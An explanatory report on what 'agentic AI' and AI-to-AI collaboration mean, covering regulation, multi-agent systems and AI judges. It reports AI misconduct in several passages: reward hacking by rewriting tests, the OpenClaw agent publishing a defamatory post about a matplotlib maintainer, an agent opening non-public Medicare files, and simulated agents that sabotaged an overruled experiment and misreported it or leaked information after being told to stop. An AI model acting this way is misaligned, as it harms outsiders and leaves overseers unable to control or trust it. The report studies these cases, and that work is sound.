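# Agentic AI and AI-to-AI collaboration: what the terms mean, and what happens when AIs supervise and train one another

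## What "agentic AI" and "AI-to-AI collaboration" mean

"Agentic AI" usually means an AI system that works toward a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Someone asks it to book a trip or repair a program, and it searches, clicks, writes and corrects itself until it finishes or gives up. "AI-to-AI collaboration" is a looser phrase for arrangements in which AI systems use each other's output. Several may divide a problem, one may check another's answer, or one may supply the scores that developers use to train another. The two terms overlap, and some researchers and public bodies use "agentic AI" only for groups of AIs, so its meaning can differ between a developer's manual and a regulator's guidance.

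Nearly all these systems are built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next. The model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers measure and bill for a model's use by the token, so tokens are also the usual unit for comparing the costs of different arrangements.

### The agent loop

By itself, a language model only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. In the loop that *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of how regulators and developers define agentic AI, describes, the software prompts the model to generate text and interprets that text as a call to a tool, such as a web search or a database. It executes the call, adds the result to the model's input text, and repeats until a stopping condition is met. *AI Agents vs. Agentic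 AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025) describes the same cycle in a system from the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude operates a computer by mouse and keyboard. The system receives a goal, decides on an action, performs it, observes the result and starts again.

Each turn adds to the text the model has to process, so a long job can use far more tokens than you would expect from the length of its final answer. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, normally stay fixed while the loop runs. Osmond and Jego point out that what product descriptions call an agent's memory is mostly stored text that the software retrieves and feeds back in.

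People can step in at any point in an agent's work, or not at all. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from agents that need human confirmation for every action to agents that need none.

Training changes a model's weights. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt tasks many times, score the attempts, and adjust the weights to make the kinds of output that scored well more likely. The score can come from a person, an automated check (such as whether a program passes its tests) or another AI. An AI that scores, compares or accepts another AI's output is called a judge model. Its verdicts are called AI feedback when developers use them to train another model.

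Every grader has flaws, and models tend to learn during training to exploit them, earning a good score without doing the task. This is called reward hacking. For example, a model that should repair a program might rewrite the test so that it always passes. Distillation, another way of training one AI on another's output, doesn't need a score. Developers train a student model on text that a teacher model has produced.

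### One agent or several?

In their review, Sapkota and colleagues define an "AI agent" as a single system that uses tools to complete a well-defined job, such as sorting email or answering customers. They reserve "agentic AI" for systems of several specialised agents that break up a goal, allocate the parts and coordinate the results, such as teams of robots and multi-agent research assistants.

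The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes much the same distinction. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026) quotes its view that agents are single systems, while agentic AI "goes further by coordinating multiple agents". Osmond and Jego quote a 2025 European Commission report that defines agentic AI less consistently, first by autonomous decision-making and action, which one system could manage alone, and then as "a multi-agent system in which each agent performs a specific subtask". The Commission's help desk for the EU's AI law writes more cautiously, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, that the term "sometimes" describes configurations of several agents and that its relation to "AI agent" is "still evolving".

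The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tried to clarify the terms in February 2026 with *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which collects the features that existing definitions cite most often. Darous counts around ten definitions in it. A post on the OECD's AI site, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, summarizes the result. It says the two terms are closely related but not interchangeable, and that "agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents that split up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision. That description combines two properties, coordination among several agents and long operation with little supervision. A single agent that runs unsupervised for a week has only the second. Inria Chile (2026), the Chilean arm of the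 French computing institute, also combines them, and reports that all the definitions it compares share both a level of autonomy and "orchestrated multi-agent collaboration".

Osmond and Jego call this a category error. They argue that "agentic" describes behaviour, which comes from the loop and the tools. One model in a loop that can change records in a live database is already highly agentic. Several models that have no tools and only exchange messages may have very little effect on the world. Whether an agent can move money or delete files depends on its permissions, not on how many models are involved.

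This disagreement is partly about words. The EDPS does not deny that a single system can act by itself, but it uses another name for such a system. Osmond and Jego still seem right to worry that a rule written for "agentic AI" in the narrow sense will leave out a lone agent with dangerous permissions. But they go too far when they treat the number of agents as simply the wrong thing to look at. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, study behaviour that arises from the interaction of components and cannot be deduced from each one separately. In one of their scenarios, trading agents in an electricity market all follow the same signal, or settle into tacit collusion on prices. Checking each agent's permissions separately would not reveal either problem.

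Other bodies never adopted the narrow sense. Darous, an engineer at the French data protection authority, the CNIL, compared their usage in August 2026, and his quotations show how much it varies. Britain's data protection regulator applies "agentic AI" to even a single language model that someone has integrated with other tools. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. Its agentic system, in Darous's summary, consists of "one or more" agents. The French advisory council CIANum makes no distinction between the terms. Darous concludes that institutions generally mean a multi-agent system, but he traces agentic properties to an agent's ability to act on its environment and change it, which a single agent can do.

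Vicent Botti (2025) argues in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that the dispute is unnecessary because computer scientists settled the vocabulary decades ago. In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings defined an intelligent agent as a computing system, situated in an environment, that acts flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. Its usual properties are autonomy, reactivity (it responds to changes), proactivity (it takes the initiative) and the social ability to deal with other agents. Agents that interact, whether they cooperate or compete, form a multi-agent system. Researchers in the field had their own conferences, and from 1996 a foundation issued standards for how agents from different makers should communicate. The word "agentic" came from psychology, where Albert Bandura used it in 1986 for people's capacity to act intentionally and control their surroundings.

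Botti has a point that "multi-agent system" already names the group, which leaves "agentic" free to describe how a system behaves. But the classical definition of an agent is wide enough to include a thermostat, one of Botti's own examples, so it gives a regulator little help in deciding which agents deserve attention. The classical account of a multi-agent system also concerns agents that interact in a shared environment, which does not comfortably fit a judge model whose scores shaped another model's weights months earlier.

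### Two questions that vary independently

"AI-to-AI collaboration" has no standard definition. The closest term in the literature is perhaps "interacting AI", which Darius and colleagues offer as a broader name for agentic AI. A working definition also has to cover training, so this report uses "AI-to-AI collaboration" for any arrangement in which one AI's output serves as a subtask, verdict or training signal for another AI. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of "collaboration", since it includes an AI judge that rejects every answer it sees.

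In the rest of this report, "agentic AI" has its wider sense of AI that acts over many steps with little human approval, whether one agent or several. This leaves two separate questions about any system. How far does it act without a person's approval? Does one AI use another's output, and if so, for what purpose?

The answers can come in any combination. A lone coding agent may stop for permission before every command, while an agent on OpenClaw, free software for running a personal agent, may work alone with hardly any approval. Darous notes that groups vary just as much, since a user can start each agent by hand and carry the results from one to the next, or the agents can coordinate entirely by themselves. A judge model that scores another model's essays for training is clearly one AI serving another, even though neither model needs to use a tool or affect anything outside the computer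 it runs on.

Osmond and Jego would object to the first question because they see the step from a single answer to a loop as a difference in kind, not degree. That is a fair description of the step into the loop, but autonomy still varies within it. They describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's text and the execution of a call, and a company can require that step for some calls and waive it for others. Lawyers who draft contracts for agents already treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) defines it as the degree to which a company lets an agent initiate or complete actions, and allows one agent to have different levels for different tasks.

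### One bug, fixed four ways

Suppose a company sells accounting software, and customers complain that exported tables are missing their last row. The code that copies the rows stops one row too early, which is a common mistake.

The company could give the job to one agent working alone. The agent searches the code for the export function, runs a test that reproduces the fault, changes a line, runs the test again and saves the repair. Nannini and colleagues list these steps, along with putting the new code on a trial server, as the ordinary work of a coding agent. Any failure comes from the agent's own errors and permissions, or from reward hacking if its training rewarded it for passing tests by any route. An agent trained that way might add the missing row only for the sample tables in the test.

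A lead agent with subagents would instead split the job. One subagent reproduces the fault, another looks for the same mistake in the code for other file formats, and a third writes new tests. The lead agent's output becomes the subagents' tasks, and they send their results back to it. The company may get its repair sooner, and the second subagent may find a bug that no customer has reported yet. But the company pays for tokens several times over because each subagent has to read much of the same code, and a vague instruction from the lead agent can lead a subagent to repair the wrong thing.

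In a writer-and-reviewer setup, one AI proposes the change and a second, acting as judge model, accepts it or sends it back with objections. The reviewer might notice, for example, that the new line crashes on an empty table. Its verdict affects only this repair. If both agents run on the same underlying model, however, they may miss the same errors, and then the reviewer's acceptance raises confidence in the change without providing much evidence that it works.

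The last version uses the reviewer during training. Before any customer complains, developers have the writer attempt thousands of repairs, have the reviewer score each one, and use reinforcement learning to make the high-scoring kinds of repair more likely. This is called AI feedback. Afterwards the writer fixes the export function alone, but the reviewer's scores still affect every repair it makes, for every customer. If the reviewer gave higher scores to long, confident explanations, the writer has probably learned to produce them, whether or not the code works.

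From outside, the first and last versions look the same, with one agent running one loop and repairing one line. Counting the agents at work doesn't distinguish them, because the AI-to-AI part happened earlier. In any of the four versions, the company can choose whether to have an engineer confirm each change. An AI reviewer's acceptance doesn't replace that confirmation, because no person has looked at the change.

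### What the choice of definition changes in law

If a legislature wrote the narrow definition into a rule, the rule would cover the lead agent with its subagents, and probably the writer with its reviewer. It would not cover the lone agent or the trained writer, though either might have the same permissions. A developer could avoid the rule by merging a group into a single agent with all of the group's access. The test that Osmond and Jego prefer, a loop plus tools, would cover all four.

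For the moment this is mostly hypothetical. Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI anywhere, and the EDPS wording is a description with no legal force. The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues think the legislature left the term out deliberately, choosing to regulate AI systems of any architecture so that it would not have to keep updating its definitions. The European Commission's preliminary view is that the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model are enough to cover agents. However, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reports that the EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the Act's definition may not capture what agents do autonomously.

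If the Commission is right, the number of agents hardly affects how heavy the legal duties are. According to Nannini and colleagues, the duties depend on the field in which the agent works, the kind of external action it takes, and whose rights are at stake. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether it consists of one agent or twelve. The bug-fixing agent falls mainly under transparency rules, and also under a separate cybersecurity law if its code ends up in products with digital elements. The Commission says the transparency rules start on 2 August 2026 and the high-risk duties on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. A model's level of autonomy and its use of tools can, however, be decisive when the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk, which brings further duties for its developer.

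American bills define their subject differently again. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), written for the June draft, includes "custodial user agent" among its key terms but not "agentic AI". The draft defines a custodial user agent as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf, within a limited scope and with the right to revoke (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Because the definition depends on this authorisation, a single shopping assistant could qualify, while even the most elaborate group of coding agents would not if it dealt with no such platform for a user.

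Agents built on someone else's model also raise the question of who is responsible when something goes wrong. Nannini and colleagues read the AI Act as regulating the model and the agent separately. The model's provider has one set of duties, the agent's provider has another, and whoever deploys the agent has a third, though the agent's provider and deployer may be the same firm. Osmond and Jego think this scheme breaks down when a deployer takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and gives it write access to a customer database, because the deployer has then created the agent's powers. Nannini and colleagues' reading seems to resolve much of that complaint, because it treats the agent as a system with its own provider. But establishing which firm must keep the technical records doesn't settle which firm must pay for a ruined database.

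In the United States, much of that second matter depends on general law and contracts. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports advice from Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, that negligence, product liability and the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices are starting points, and that all three apply to the company's conduct and never to the model. Panellists expected harder cases where several parties had modified an open-source model. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026 would expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) discusses the bill alongside one large provider's commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

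The number of agents matters when a court has to trace a harm to its cause. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center imagines an agent that spreads a task across thousands of subagents, making it hard for anyone to reconstruct who decided what. Harm can also occur without any agent malfunctioning, as in a market crash described in Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, where automated trading programs reacted to one another and briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in value.

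If the trained writer in the bug example corrupts a customer's accounts because of a habit it learned from the reviewer's scores, the customer's records of the repair will show only one agent and one bad edit. The developer that trained the model holds the evidence about the scores. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

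## One agent acting alone: the OpenClaw agent and the matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. A volunteer rejected the change, and the agent published an attack that named him. No other AI gave the agent its tasks or checked its work, so the incident is a fairly clean example of what can go wrong when one agent acts with almost no supervision.

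### The rejected change and the attack

Anyone can propose a change to matplotlib, and volunteers called maintainers, including Scott Shambaugh, decide whether to accept it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) writes that the library is downloaded about 130 million times a month and describes a surge of poor contributions written with coding agents. In response, the maintainers required a person who understands the code to vouch for every new contribution.

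Willison (2026) recounts in *12th February 2026* that the agent chose a task labelled "Good first issue", which maintainers use to set tasks aside for beginners. The task was a possible speed-up. Shambaugh had found it, measured it and written out the solution, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. He wanted a newcomer to learn from it, so he closed the agent's proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story".

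To write the post of about 1,100 words, the agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the internet for personal information about him. The post attributed the rejection to insecurity and called it prejudice. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent later apologised. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* quotes its promise to "do better about reading project policies before contributing". The agent then kept proposing changes to other projects. The matplotlib maintainers eventually decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have merged the code no matter who had written it.

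### What the operator set up, and what they knew

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes OpenClaw as a set of instruction files, a connector to outside services such as email, and a timer. The timer matters most here because it starts the agent's loop on a schedule, without anyone typing a request. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Northeastern University's Bau Lab, says the agent also has its own files and memory and keeps running even when no one is talking to it. One of the instruction files, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality, and the default version tells the agent to update the file as it learns who it is.

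Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in part, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in such projects and propose the fixes. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator told it to schedule its own reminders to check for replies and look for new projects, and to blog often about its work so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

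By this account, the operator did not order the attack or read it before the agent published it. They learned of the bad reaction from the agent and replied only that it "should act more professional". After that they could no longer claim ignorance, but they left the agent running. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that they have not explained why.

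### What remains unverified

Shambaugh thinks it about 75% likely that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval. He puts the chance that the operator directed or approved it at 20%, and the chance that a person was pretending to be an agent at 5%.

Shambaugh's best evidence is a record of the account's activity on GitHub, the site where the project hosts its code. The account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, so it is very unlikely that a person did all the posting by hand. But the operator could still have sent the agent a message during those first eight hours, since they could write to it at any time and nobody outside has seen those messages. The agent said that guidance came only afterwards, but this is weak evidence because it claimed in the same comment to have deployed itself. Apart from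 the activity record, the case for full autonomy depends a good deal on the word of an anonymous operator who has an obvious interest in playing down their part.

The origin of the personality file is just as uncertain. The published version describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes the instruction "Don't stand down". The operator says they don't know when that instruction was added. The agent may have added it, possibly after using Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but spelling mistakes elsewhere in the file suggest that a person wrote at least part of it. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so it is hard to tell whose model wrote the attack.

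Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, call the incident a real-world warning sign and state as fact that the agent acted to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. The claim about intent seems too strong. The post does read like pressure, but a language model trained on many angry public complaints might write another without any plan to get its code merged.

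### What autonomy adds

Suppose the 75% account is right. Then the operator had delegated much more than programming. The agent needed a GitHub account to propose fixes, but it also had a blog and standing permission to post publicly, and nobody had to approve a post about a named person before it appeared. Requiring approval for such posts would have stopped the attack without affecting the coding.

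The instructions were also too vague to guide the agent in the situation that arose. SOUL.md told the agent to push back when it was right. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it prohibited being an "asshole" and leaking private material, and allowed everything else. But it didn't explain what would break that rule, or what to do when a project did not want contributions from AI. An employee would probably have asked, but this agent had standing orders to work things out first and ask only if stuck, and its operator had discouraged questions.

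Shambaugh, the person harmed, hadn't installed the agent or agreed to any terms, and he could neither switch it off nor find out who could. About a quarter of the comments he saw online supported the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI had fabricated and attributed to him. Its reporter apologised.

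Shambaugh argues that the agent's exact degree of autonomy makes little difference, since personal attacks are now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. That is true for the victim, but the degree of autonomy matters for prevention. If the operator ordered the attack, a confirmation step would not have stopped it, because the operator would have confirmed it. A way to trace agents to their owners, which Shambaugh also calls for, would help whether or not the operator ordered the attack.

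MJ Rathbun seems to have used only publicly available material against Shambaugh. But in June 2026 an agent from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent that tries one route after another can find files that are accessible even though nobody meant them to be. A person who stumbles on such a file may see that it is private and stop, but an agent stops only if its training, its instructions or a technical barrier makes it. Agents acting together can cause the same kind of harm to outsiders on a larger scale, as in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face a month later.

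Neither incident has a complete public record of what the agent received and did. Simulations do, and Lynch and colleagues ran several. In one, an agent is the main research assistant on a fictional project to remove certain internal representations from a model. The agent has objected to the next experiment, and the project lead has overruled it. In the run they describe in most detail, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the experiment's data with zeros, so that the training ran but removed nothing, and then reported a successful run. It admitted the change only when the lead asked direct questions. Gemini intervened without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Most of the other eleven models sometimes blocked or altered the work and told the team. Only one of them, Kimi K2.6, hid an intervention, and it did so once.

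Those rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and tuned this one partly on Gemini. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The limits of an agent's delegated authority can also be unclear. In a second scenario, a company founder asks an agent on his laptop to help conceal a suspicious payment from investors. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much of what he asked, including removing the payment from a spreadsheet. In another, it leaked the facts to a lawyer and warned investors after the founder had told it to stop taking actions. A rule that agents must always obey would permit the concealment, and a rule that they should act on their own judgement would permit the leak.

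### What people get from coding agents

People accept these risks because agents do useful work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier attributed each meaningful decision in the transcripts to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as finished), and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each instruction led to around ten actions, sometimes more than 100.

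The agent took about twelve actions per instruction from experts in the subject and about five per instruction from novices. A long run of unsupervised actions can therefore be a sign that the person gave precise directions rather than that they stopped paying attention.

Users who knew more about the subject also got better results, with most of the gain between novices and intermediate users. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the classifier judged that the user had got what they wanted and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28 to 33%. Novices had at least partial success in 77% of sessions, and the more knowledgeable users in about 91%. Training as a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success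 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and its own model did the grading. Anthropic also could not observe whether anyone went on to use the code. More important here, the study includes only interactive sessions, in which a person keeps returning to give instructions. Anthropic says other use is a substantial share of activity. The study's 70% figure for human planning therefore does not apply to agents like MJ Rathbun, which woke itself on a timer and decided for itself which project to approach.

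### How long a task can an agent complete?

The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so an agent may finish a four-hour task in twenty minutes.

METR assembles tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It runs a model on them repeatedly and records the successes and failures. Then it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write it is

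p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the model's horizon and b the steepness of the fall. When t equals h, the fraction is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. Take a model with a horizon of four hours and, for simplicity, a steepness of 1. It would succeed on a third of eight-hour tasks and on 80% of one-hour tasks. Anyone who needs reliable work should therefore plan with much shorter tasks than the headline figure suggests.

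*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated the time horizon, the task length at which a model fails half the time, at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its later Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview that same month and could establish only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, so the true value may be slightly or far above that. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks. Estimating a horizon requires enough tasks on which the model often fails, and METR has few tasks that long, so a handful of results and the assumed shape of the curve largely determine the estimate.

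### Why long tasks fail, and what a reviewer could add

Length is an obstacle because each added step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, every step has to be right, and errors at different steps are independent, its chance of completing the task falls below one half at 69 steps and is about 13% (0.99^200) at 200 steps.

If a second AI checks each step and catches 80% of the errors, and the agent corrects every error caught, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%. The chance of completing 200 steps rises to 0.998 to the power of 200, or about 67%. The number of steps the agent has a 50% chance of completing rises from 69 to 346, about five times as many.

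This gain depends on the reviewer's misses being independent of the writer's errors. They may not be when both run on the same model, since identical agents tend to make identical choices. Suppose half of the writer's errors come from misunderstandings that the reviewer shares, and the reviewer catches none of those but 80% of the rest. The reviewer then catches only 40% of all errors, and the chance of completing 200 steps is about 30%.

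| Steps | No reviewer | Reviewer catches 80% of errors | Reviewer catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 90% | 74% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% | 55% |
| 200 | 13% | 67% | 30% |
| 500 | under 1% | 37% | 5% |

A real agent's error rate varies. It can run a test, see it fail and try again, so a lone agent often does better than the first column shows if the task gives it clear feedback. Reviewers also raise false alarms, which waste time and may lead the writer to break something that worked. A reviewer told only to look for faults in the code would have had no reason to object to MJ Rathbun's blog post.

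## Dividing one problem among many agents: from Anthropic's Research system to OpenAI's 10,000 agents

A reviewer makes each step of a long job more reliable, but one agent still has to take all the steps. Developers can also split the job between a lead agent and subagents. Anthropic built a research tool this way in 2025, with a few subagents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof after putting about 10,000 agents, more loosely organized, on one mathematical problem. The headline figures make the extra agents' contribution look easier to establish than it is in both cases.

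### How Anthropic's Research system works

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Claude's Research feature. One of its test questions calls for the names of all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms.

The lead agent first makes a plan and saves it outside its working text, because the system cuts that text off at 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. Then it writes an assignment for each subagent, with an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover.

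Three to five subagents usually start at once. Each one searches, assesses the results, searches again and sends back a condensed report. Every subagent has its own context window (the text a model can process at one time), so together they can read much more than a single agent could. The lead agent waits for the whole batch, merges the reports and decides whether it needs another round. Once the lead agent has enough, a separate citation agent matches claims in the draft to the passages in the source documents that support them.

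Matching a claim to a source is a narrower task than judging whether the source is good. Early versions of the system regularly chose content farms (sites written to rank well in search engines) over academic papers and personal blogs. Human testers noticed this, and Anthropic then added advice on source quality to the agents' instructions.

Most of the other early failures came from poor delegation. The lead agent once gave its subagents an assignment that amounted to "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Some early versions started 50 subagents for a simple question. In response, Anthropic added rules to the lead agent's instructions about how much effort to use: one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison,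 and more than ten for complex research.

In the 2025 design, the lead agent also couldn't redirect subagents once they were running, the subagents couldn't talk to each other, and one slow search could hold up everything. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, still recommends starting with a lead agent and subagents, but it describes the lead agent as an information bottleneck. If a subagent checking a program's security finds a flaw that matters to another subagent checking its design, the finding has to pass through the lead agent, which may not recognise its importance. After several such handoffs, details tend to get lost in the summaries.

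### The gain and the bill in 2025

With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, Research outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. Anthropic published the percentage but not the two systems' scores. The figure appears to be a relative gain, which could mean a rise from 20 points to 38 or from 40 to 76.

In Anthropic's data, single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems such as Research used about 15 times as many. From these figures, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) calculates that multi-agent systems used 3.75 times as many tokens as single agents. The 90.2% figure therefore compares systems with unequal token budgets.

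Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help apply enough tokens to the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent can't always use more tokens, because its context window fills up. Splitting the work among several agents gets around that limit. Anthropic also warned that the method suited coding less well than research, because fewer parts of a coding job can be done independently.

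All these figures are for models from the first half of 2025. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did, so a newer model could easily change the comparison.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, called a singularity or blowup. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

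On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that blowup can happen when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The official problem has four versions, of which A and B ask for a proof of smoothness and C and D ask for a proof of breakdown. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out that most people who speak of "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean a fluid with no such force acting on it, which OpenAI's construction doesn't address.

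The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI considers significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message other agents in their group. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, and it found it about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, and verifying it.

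OpenAI counts 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for the Navier–Stokes work. If 10,000 agents produced all of it, each would have averaged about 270 messages and 13 million tokens. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would cost a customer $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI's own costs were probably lower, and Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside guess of about $1 million for the computing.

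### What people contributed

OpenAI's staff chose the problems and decided how to divide them among the agents. They gave versions A and B to some groups, which looked for a proof of smoothness, and versions C and D to others, which looked for a breakdown. They also added some easier questions, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity (the internal friction that smooths out a flow). Nearly 100 agents settled a version of that question in about 50 hours.

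Seeing this, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler result, and switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

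The AIs did the mathematics, but people acted as a sort of lead agent, allocating effort and carrying findings between groups of agents that couldn't communicate directly. We don't know whether the agents would have dropped the unpromising problems by themselves.

Earlier mathematics also mattered, though how much is still disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had worked for about a year with Claude and Codex on fluids driven by smooth forces. The day before OpenAI's announcement, they posted proofs of blowup for the forced Euler equations and a related system. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI set its model to work on the problem after hearing about the pair's work. OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort and that the pair were first to prove the forced Euler result. It says that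 neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication, though it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. A rumour that someone has solved a problem is useful information because it suggests that others can solve it too.

### How far others have checked the proof

The argument starts with a spinning vortex that shrinks and speeds up. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, explain the later steps. By itself, the vortex doesn't satisfy the equations, because a large stress is left over in a ring around its centre. The proof cancels that stress by adding rapidly oscillating pulses, which the surrounding flow first amplifies and viscosity then damps. On average, the momentum that the pulses carry supplies what was missing. Smaller errors remain, and repeated rounds of correction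 reduce them until the remainder is smooth enough to count as an external force. The greatest speed in the fluid grows at least in proportion to

(1 − t)^(−(1 + δ)/2)

where t is time and δ is a positive number below 1/200. As t approaches 1, this becomes infinite.

Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University, claim no original contribution, but they changed some steps instead of copying them. This is encouraging because it suggests that the construction makes sense to specialists, though their exposition doesn't replace a referee's review.

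Because the proof passed the Lean check, the theorem is almost certainly true if the formal statement matches the Clay problem. But the Lean proof differs from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that one estimate needs control of four extra derivatives in the written proof but five in the closest Lean version. Another estimate has a different bound and a different supporting argument in Lean. They also gave GPT-6 Astra a deliberately wrong proof of a simple fact about a cubic polynomial, and it returned a correct Lean proof of the same fact. A program that corrects errors as it translates can therefore produce a valid Lean proof from a faulty written one.

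Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

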